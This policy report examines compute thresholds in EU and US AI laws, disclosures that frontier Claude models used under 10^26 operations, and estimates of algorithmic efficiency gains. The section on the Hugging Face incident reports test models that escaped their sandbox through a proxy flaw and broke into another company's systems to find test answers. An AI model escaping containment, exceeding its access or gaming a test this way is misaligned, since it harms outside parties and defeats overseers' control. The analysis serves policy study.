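# Training compute as a signal of dangerous AI development, and what is weakening it

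## What does training compute tell a government about AI development?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have used it to decide which models and developers deserve official attention. Their rules set a compute threshold, and a developer whose model exceeds it must report to an authority, publish safety documents or run tests. Developers below the threshold have far fewer obligations, and in some places none.

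The threshold is meant to help officials pick out the models that need testing. Companies and universities train many models, but very few could help anyone cause large-scale harm, and testing them all would waste developers' and officials' time. Officials also want to hear about a risky model before it exists, while there is still time to secure it. Training compute is a single number that a developer can estimate before training starts. It is harder to determine how much officials can learn from it about the finished model.

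### Operations, speed and the stages of training

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One operation is, for instance, a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. Chip makers quote speed in operations per second, written FLOP/s, which is easy to confuse with the total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in the same week would take about 53,000 of these chips running at full speed.

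Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning on narrower sets of examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Once the developer releases the model, each answer uses further computation, known as inference compute. One answer uses almost none compared with a training run, but the total across hundreds of millions of users can exceed the computation used in training by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Compute thresholds count only the computation used in training.

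### How to estimate a training run

For most language models a short formula gives the pretraining total. The model reads text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. For each token it makes a forward pass, which produces a prediction and costs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass then works out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

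C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 120 billion parameters and 14 trillion training tokens, the estimate is 6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.4 × 10^13), or about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is right at the European threshold. The formula holds for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, N is the number in use.

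Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) allows them to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. Suppose the developer of the 120-billion-parameter model trains it on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If training achieves half that speed, as the Commission's examples assume, the run would take about 24 days.

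The Commission allows estimates of training compute to be off by 30% in either direction. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% increase took only about ten weeks. They concluded that the exact method of counting compute was not critical.

They recommended counting only pretraining compute, because published scaling results described pretraining and fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total. The largest addition they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so a new count for each version would be a heavy burden. Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count more than pretraining. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois all include fine-tuning, and the three state laws also name reinforcement learning.

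### Reports from developers and sight of the hardware

A government normally relies on the developer to report that a training run has passed 10^25 operations, because nobody can see this from outside. The European Commission's *Article 52*, a page with the current text of that part of the AI Act, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after its model passes that threshold, or after the provider learns that it will. The Commission can also designate a model that nobody reported, but only once it learns of the model.

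Large training runs need thousands of specialised processors, which draw power and appear in the accounts of chip sellers and cloud companies. An outsider who knows how many chips a site holds can calculate the most computation it could have used for training. For example, 10,000 H100s running at full speed for thirty days could perform at most about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. But one big training run may look much the same from outside as fifty small ones or a month of answering customers' questions. Outsiders can therefore check a site's hardware but can't tell from it which model was trained, and a developer's report, which does describe a particular model, still needs checking.

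US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a threshold for training runs and a separate reporting duty for computing clusters above a certain capacity per second. Heim and Koessler point out that the cluster rule applied to merely possessing equipment, which an owner could use to run models as well as to train them. The order also told American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to identify their customers. Cloud companies are well placed to do this because they can measure how much computation a customer uses without seeing the customer's model or data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The compute thresholds that remain in American and European law apply to training runs, not clusters.

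### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argued that compute was the best available way to pick out models for closer examination. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches nearly the same conclusion and lists nearly the same advantages.

Training compute is useful to a government mainly because it is linked to a model's capabilities. Researchers have found that a model's loss, its error in predicting data, falls predictably as developers increase compute, data and parameters together. These patterns are known as scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks, but that improvement is much less smooth. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Early versions scored close to zero on arithmetic, then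 performance jumped to well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. The article responds that people often care about all-or-nothing outcomes, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

How dangerous a capable model is also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. So compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability and capability tracks risk, but each does so imperfectly. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They also describe its link to capability as perhaps the most controversial part of their case, and the researcher Sara Hooker had already questioned that link in print.

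The main reason to use training compute, though it is a crude proxy, is that better measures come too late or cost too much. A capability test needs a finished or partly trained model. A developer planning a run that costs millions of dollars has already chosen the model's size and the amount of data, so it can calculate the compute in advance. An authority can then ask for good security before there is a model to steal. Cloud providers can check the figure afterwards without learning trade secrets.

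Training compute also reflects how much a developer spends, so a high enough threshold exempts small developers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that chip time costs about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 FLOP and $70 million for one of 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. Few universities or start-ups spend that much on one model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP by 2017, but over 200 had done so by the time the article appeared. As computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers smaller and smaller organisations.

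Heim and Koessler's argument about evasion is less convincing. They observe that a developer might tune a model to score badly on a particular benchmark while leaving its real abilities intact, but that cutting the compute would make the model itself worse. That is true for a fixed training method, but better methods deliver the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler class this as natural progress rather than circumvention, which is fair to the developer but doesn't help the regulator much, since the model ends up below the threshold either way.

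Both works propose compute as a filter that triggers scrutiny, not as a measure of how dangerous a model is. In Heim and Koessler's scheme, a developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The developer must also take a few precautions, which it may drop if they prove unnecessary. The test results then determine which lasting safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler argue that the cruder the metric, the lighter and easier to reverse the duties attached to it should be. Regulators in other fields already use thresholds this way. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, without treating the user count as a measure of harm.

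The dangerous models that training compute is known to miss are mostly specialised. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, used very little compute compared with a large language model. When researchers used MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical weapons agents. Executive Order 14110 partly addressed this gap with a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

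A filter can be useful even if it makes some mistakes, but missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one. The developer of a harmless model that gets flagged does some unnecessary paperwork and testing, while a dangerous model that gets through may never face the later, more precise tests, because nothing has triggered them.

### The rules in December 2026

| Rule | Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Revenue test | Status in December 2026 |
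|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological sequence data) | Notice to the government of current and planned training; security of model weights; results of safety tests | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk; notice to the Commission, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | None | Duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
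| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | All covered developers: a public report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | More than $500 million a year, for the large-developer duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement from large developers | As in California | Signed and amended; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
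| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Much as in New York, with a yearly independent audit of large developers | As in California | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |

The European rule is the closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". A provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other criteria. The Commission can also amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and must do so when necessary. The recital behind the article, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* reproduces, describes the number as an "initial threshold" that capability benchmarks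 should supplement. Enforcement has begun, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's powers took effect.

In the three American states, the compute threshold is part of a definition, and the laws don't cover models at or below it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations to train. In ordinary usage, a frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so a model can meet one definition without meeting the other. California's definition of a developer covers anyone who has started a training run and intends to use that much compute, so it can apply before a model reaches the threshold. New York's definition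 can too.

The laws then divide developers by revenue. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations but earns less than $500 million a year still has to publish a report with the model and tell the state about serious incidents, but it does not need a safety framework. New York originally used compute to define large developers too, and switched to revenue in the amendments of March 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Only large developers face the civil penalties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

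California's legislature seems to have expected the compute threshold to become outdated. It acknowledges in the statute's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. A separate provision requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with its first recommendations due by 1 January 2027. The department must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler claimed all three among the advantages of compute, so any replacement will be judged on the same criteria.

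### What the thresholds take for granted

All of these rules assume that capability tracks training compute closely enough for the models that deserve scrutiny to exceed the threshold. Heim and Koessler expected this link to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. A fixed threshold in a state statute depends more on the change being gradual than the European presumption does, because the legislature must pass an amendment before the law can cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

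Compute thresholds are also based on the assumption that the count covers the work that makes a model capable. Leaving out computation after pretraining looked harmless when it was about 1% of the total. Yet *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* already noted that a developer could build an equally capable system with less training compute by using more compute at run time. No threshold in the table counts run-time compute.

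Outside checks also assume that large training runs require large, visible sites. At the rate in the earlier example, 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for nearly eight months, or 100,000 of them for about three and a half weeks. An installation of that size is hard to hide from a cloud company or a government that is looking for it. If a developer could split the work among many smaller sites, or run it on uncounted chips abroad, the legal duty to report might well remain, but the authority would have little to check the report against.

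## Do today's legal thresholds still catch the most capable models?

Leading developers seldom publish how much computation they use to train a model, so outsiders have mostly had to estimate which models exceed the American threshold of 10^26 operations. On 4 December 2026, two co-founders of Anthropic said that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that many took considerably fewer.

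### What Anthropic disclosed

The figure appeared in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post about whether developers could use pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to decide when to slow down. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, gave the same figure on X at about the same time. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 covered both statements in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). It reported that McCandlish also said people often overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, and that the true figures matter for regulation.

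Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 operations, even if it didn't limit the pace of its research. Kaplan attributes this to better algorithms, which the next section examines. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. So a company could keep buying chips and building data centres while none of its models came near the legal threshold.

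Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower the threshold for large developers to 10^25. The disclosure supports that request, so the company has an interest in how lawmakers read it. But the change would bring more of Anthropic's own models under the law, so the company has little obvious reason to understate its figures.

Anthropic did not publish a total for each model or explain its counting method. McCandlish later clarified that the totals include post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. The American laws also count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, so leaving out post-training would have been the simplest way for the figure to mislead.

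California's 10^26 threshold counts integer and floating-point operations alike, with no adjustment for precision. Chips perform 8-bit operations at least twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Two training runs could therefore use the same chips for the same number of weeks, with only the one using 8-bit arithmetic exceeding the threshold.

### Which models are probably above the line

"Most of the models released in 2026" is a looser description than it may seem, because Anthropic's releases that year included small, cheap models such as Haiku 5.5 as well as its largest ones, and the small ones help make up the majority. But the statement also covers models that pushed the frontier, so the small models can't account for all of it.

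Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of training runs on LessWrong, pointed out in backslashN's thread that the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. The models below that threshold would then be earlier ones, probably from the Opus 4 series and possibly Opus 5. Nesov had previously guessed that Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, equivalent to about 50,000 H100 chips, but cut this to about 25,000 chips after the disclosure. These are an outsider's inferences from prices and chip speeds, and the size of the revision suggests how uncertain they are.

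On this reading, the American threshold still catches Anthropic's best released models, but it may not for long. Nesov considers a case where Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and training methods have since become about three times as efficient. A developer using the newer methods could then match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, almost exactly the legal threshold.

The threshold could also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one. Anthropic scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5, released in June, scored 169.9, and Opus 5.5, released in September, scored 177.4. Anthropic's disclosure leaves open the possibility that Fable 5 used more than 10^26 operations and that Opus 5.5, contrary to Nesov's guess, used fewer. In that case, California would require a public report on Fable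 5 but not on Opus 5.5.

The disclosure also doesn't cover models that Anthropic has not released. 机器之心 lists three of them from the charts in Kaplan's post. The latest, from November, scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, the best Claude model available to the public. Anthropic already uses the November model internally. California requires developers to report risks from internal use, but whether that requirement covers this model depends on its total compute, which Anthropic has not made public.

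The European threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American one, so it catches models trained with 3 × 10^25 or 6 × 10^25 operations, which the American threshold misses. Some of the smaller Claude models may fall below even the European threshold, though Anthropic gave no figures that would settle it. The European Commission could still designate them.

### A covered developer with uncovered models

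Under California's SB 53, one training run above 10^26 operations is enough to make a company a "frontier developer", so Anthropic qualifies if Nesov is right about the Fable models. Anthropic is also a large company, and California regulates large companies, which may make the issues above seem unimportant.

But the duties that follow apply to particular models. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and it must report only incidents that involve its frontier models. The California Legislature's digest of the bill describes the risk assessments as covering internal use of the developer's "frontier models". In each case, the phrase has its statutory meaning, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

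A hypothetical company with revenue of $2 billion a year trains model A with 2 × 10^26 operations. A year later, it uses better methods to train a more capable model, B, with 6 × 10^25 operations. The company must publish a report on A, tell the state about critical incidents involving it, and summarise the risks of using it internally. None of these requirements apply to B. The company may publish the same information about B voluntarily, as many developers do, but it can choose what to include.

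If the company had never trained A, it would not be a frontier developer, and SB 53 would not apply to it. Its revenue would make no difference, because the $500 million test only separates large frontier developers from other frontier developers. Kaplan thinks it may become possible for a company to stay at the frontier this way, without ever making a training run large enough to count.

Legislators narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by a California Assembly committee. Among other changes, they left out models below the compute threshold, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million.

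The gap is a problem because SB 53 is mostly a law for gathering information. Ziosi (2026) explains in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. It lets companies design their own safety practices and has them disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. If the strongest models are outside the definition, that evidence comes disproportionately from models that happened to use a lot of training compute. An official who finds no incident report for a model also can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the developer had no duty to report.

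### The Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test on two of its models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. According to a California Assembly committee, the models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy connecting their isolated test environment to the internet, and escaped through it. They then broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they had inferred the test answers might be stored.

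SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the hack. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI made it public itself, and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Those breakouts did not trigger the law either.

Public explanations suggest that the incident fell outside SB 53 because of the law's reporting threshold, not its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the incident did not meet the reporting threshold, which depends on what happened rather than on the number of operations in training. Most of the statute's categories of critical safety incident require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion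 in damage. Another category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in at another company that injures nobody does not easily fit any of these categories.

OpenAI's own proposals are about the same gap. Constantin reports that the company asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, including conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. With those amendments, the law would cover an event like the one at Hugging Face if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. Models below that threshold are not frontier models under the statute, so a wider definition of "incident" would not bring them under the law.

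California published the results of a review of its AI safety laws on 18 November 2026. The announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. It recommends that companies report more kinds of safety incident, and that independent testers examine models at every stage of training, development and deployment. The state would also gain the power to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the use of AI to develop more powerful versions of itself.

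Testing at every stage would cover models like the two that OpenAI was still evaluating when they broke into Hugging Face. It is much less clear how the recommendations would affect the compute threshold. They contain no compute figure, but they do propose baseline standards for "all AI companies". That might mean dropping the threshold for those standards, or just applying them to every company the law already covers, and the legislature would have to decide which. California's separate yearly review of the statute's definitions is a more natural place to propose a new threshold.

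### Forecasts of too many models

Before the disclosure, researchers who examined compute thresholds often had the opposite worry, that as computation gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually catches models far from the frontier. In spring 2025, two groups tried to forecast how many such models it would catch.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26 FLOP. They projected the total computation used for training worldwide each year, then divided it among models of different sizes based on the pattern of earlier years.

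*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, first projects the size of the largest training run in each future year from spending on chips, the computation that a dollar buys and the length of the run. It then assigns other models various fractions of that size, following the distribution from 2010 to 2024, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. It does this for three scenarios, which differ in how much developers invest, how many models they publish and how many of those come close to the largest run.

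| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Models in 2030 with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 3 | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 11 | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 56 | About 80 | 528 |

The real number of models could be higher than these projections. Epoch AI counts only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used, highly cited or state of the art. It also counts a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, while a regulator might count them separately. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built from V3, as one. Coverage also gets worse further from the frontier. When Epoch AI wrote, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 operations,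 and fewer than half of them were notable.

By early 2030, the largest training run could use about 2 × 10^29 operations, some two thousand times the American threshold. This estimate uses the median scenario, in which the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year, starting from 10^26 operations in early 2025.

Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt on some of the data behind these forecasts. Many developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI's data includes outside estimates, and Anthropic has now said that estimates for its models tend to be too high. So far it is the only developer to say this. If estimates for other companies' models are also too high, fewer models are above 10^26 today than the data suggests, and the projection starts from too high a number. Epoch AI's forecast of about 30 models by the start of 2027 can soon be checked, but an outside count would rely on the same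 kind of estimate.

The forecasts also assume that developers will keep making their largest runs bigger. If Kaplan is right that a better model often no longer needs a bigger run, developers might use their additional chips for experiments or for serving customers instead, and the number of models above 10^26 operations would rise more slowly. But Kaplan was describing what is possible, and the largest runs may well keep growing. Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model to January 2027, and Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, fifteen times the American threshold.

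A few hundred models may be a reasonable number to regulate. One company often trains several of them, and in California the heavier duties fall only on large developers. Publishing a report for each new model is little work for a company that can afford to train one. Europe's duties are heavier than California's and start at a lower threshold.

Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it made sense on the assumption that the models trained with the least compute were also the least capable. But some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are already below 10^26, and a threshold of 10^27 would exclude more models like them. Lowering the threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic proposes, would cover many of them. On Kumar and Manning's forecast, it would also slightly more than double the number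 of models that the law covers by the end of 2028.

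## How fast do better algorithms cut the compute a given capability needs?

Kaplan credits better algorithms for Anthropic's ability to advance the frontier with fewer than 10^26 operations. The usual measure of such improvements is algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If a 2026 model matches a 2024 model on the same tests but took a sixth of the compute to train, efficiency at that level rose sixfold in two years.

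Researchers use the word "algorithm" loosely here. A better algorithm can mean a redesigned model, a different procedure for adjusting its parameters, or just better training data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from data.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the improvement in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. A training run that uses 2 × 10^25 operations, with methods six times as efficient as those of the reference year, has an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The American laws count only the 2 × 10^25, so the model falls below their threshold.

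### Putting old and new models on one scale

It is hard to compare models from different years, because benchmarks go out of date. New models get nearly everything right on the old tests, and old models score close to zero on the new ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by giving every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, on the same scale. A model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the two:

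score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep the curve is for that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit lets them compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The estimated capability is 1.60 for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 2.65 for GPT-5.

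The next step relates capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

The number k measures how much capability a developer gains by using more compute, and b measures the quality of its methods. Estimating k requires models of different sizes that share the same methods and data. Three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, gave an average k of 0.168. For the most capable models at each date, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), which is about 6. So the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about sixfold a year.

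This result depends heavily on k. The compute needed falls about fourfold a year using the Llama 2 models alone, and about twentyfold using Llama 3.1 alone. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out. Their full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also assume that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small training runs as in large ones, because they had too little data to test this.

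### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

For a long time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and looked only at pretraining. The estimate is a historical average for a period that ended before reasoning models appeared. Ho has since acknowledged that the study has a serious weakness because it treats all developers as having equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this could make the estimated rate much faster or much slower.

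Other estimates are close to this one. A statistical model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) also gives about threefold. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest figures. Scher took a range of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model had, then fitted a line to their compute and release dates to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median estimate is a sixteenfold fall each year, and a weighted average is about sixtyfold.

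The individual slopes range from about twofold a year at one score to about 30,000-fold at another, partly because some lines are based on very few models or only a few months of data. A commenter on the post suspected that two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had distorted the result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher removed them and still got 16 for the median and 44 for the weighted average. The commenter withdrew that objection but still thought the method overstated progress, because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks. The commenter forecast roughly a thirteenfold fall over the year to September 2026 for one level of the index, which Scher also considered quite likely.

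| Estimate | Method | Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical model of language models from 2012 to 2023, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Statistical model, mostly pretraining | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Common capability scale, mostly pretraining | 6× | 1× to 50× |
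| Epoch AI's essay | Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher | Least compute used to reach each score, 2023 to 2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2× to 200×, around Scher's own forecast of 20× |

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range: better algorithms cut the compute a given capability needs by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. But the lower figure leaves out post-training, and the upper one is three times what Scher actually expects.

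### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher measures catch-up, which is how fast the compute requirement falls once somebody has reached a capability. Ho and colleagues try to measure how much improved methods help at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster, because followers know that the goal is achievable, can copy published methods, and can train on the leading model's outputs. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained on such outputs (distilled models). Catch-up is the more useful number for a compute threshold, because a follower's model has the capability and a low operation count regardless of how the follower achieved it.

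Better data accounts for another part of the measured gains. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it accounts for most of them. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by training small models on combinations of public training methods and datasets, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. At a budget of 10^19 operations, better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Improving both together cut it by a factor of only about 1.57 a year.

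That is about half the standard threefold figure. Patel and Han note that they used tiny models and mostly easy multiple-choice tests, so their study would have missed improvements that help only with large models or long texts. They also suspect that careful data filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* analyzes a public contest to train small language models quickly and finds a similar rate, about 1.6-fold a year, with the data and model size held fixed.

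Post-training is the hardest part to measure because developers publish little about how much compute they use for it. Epoch AI's essay reports that the shift to early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics benchmarks. None of the estimates in the table fully captures gains like this, which is one reason Ho's own guess is higher than the results of Ho's studies.

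Some improvements save much more compute in large training runs than in small ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a factor of 100, but the 2024 study had found a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023.

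To find the missing gains, the researchers trained models of several sizes using two designs, the modern transformer and the older LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends to the largest compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and the amount of data added another factor of 3.7, and smaller improvements brought the total gain to about 3,400-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. But as Epoch AI's essay points out, the experiments were so small that the estimate extends the trends by a factor of about 100,000.

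If this is right, small developers have gained far less from algorithms than the headline rates suggest. At 10^16 operations, the gain over a decade might be only about twentyfold, less than the improvement in chips over the same time. This doesn't help regulators much, because legal thresholds are set at 10^25 or 10^26 operations, where improvements of this kind bring the largest gains.

A better reason to doubt that past rates will continue is that the rate depends on which old method the researcher compares with, as Gundlach and colleagues show. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the increase in size alone raises the efficiency advantage over LSTMs by about 63% a year, but the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about twofold. So a long-run average that starts from LSTMs may exaggerate how quickly developers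 will improve on today's methods. Scher's estimate is less exposed to this problem, since it compares recent models with each other, but it covers only about two years.

### How quickly a capability slips below a threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a constant factor g each year, then after t years it is:

C(t) = C0 / g^t

where C0 is the compute needed today. Suppose some dangerous capability currently takes 10^26 operations, which is the American threshold. It will take 10^25, the European threshold, once g^t equals 10, so t = 1 / log10(g).

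| Yearly factor (g) | Time for the compute needed to halve | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 | Compute needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 years | 2.8 × 10^22 |

The last row is an extreme case. It implies a 3,600-fold improvement in two years, and nobody has shown that catch-up can continue at that rate for the same capability. But even the first two rows are a problem for a threshold written into a statute. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, a capability that requires the American threshold's compute today would require only the European threshold's in about 15 months. California's yearly review of its definitions, followed by a vote in the legislature, could easily take that long.

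The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls faster than the compute it needs, because chips also improve. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses an estimate that the training compute a dollar buys grows by about 1.3 times a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 a year (g = 6), the cost falls by a factor of about 7.8 a year. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that 10^26 operations take $70 million in chip time. The cost of matching the capability that buys would fall to $7 million in a little over a year. Far more companies could afford that, and none of them would need to cross the American threshold.

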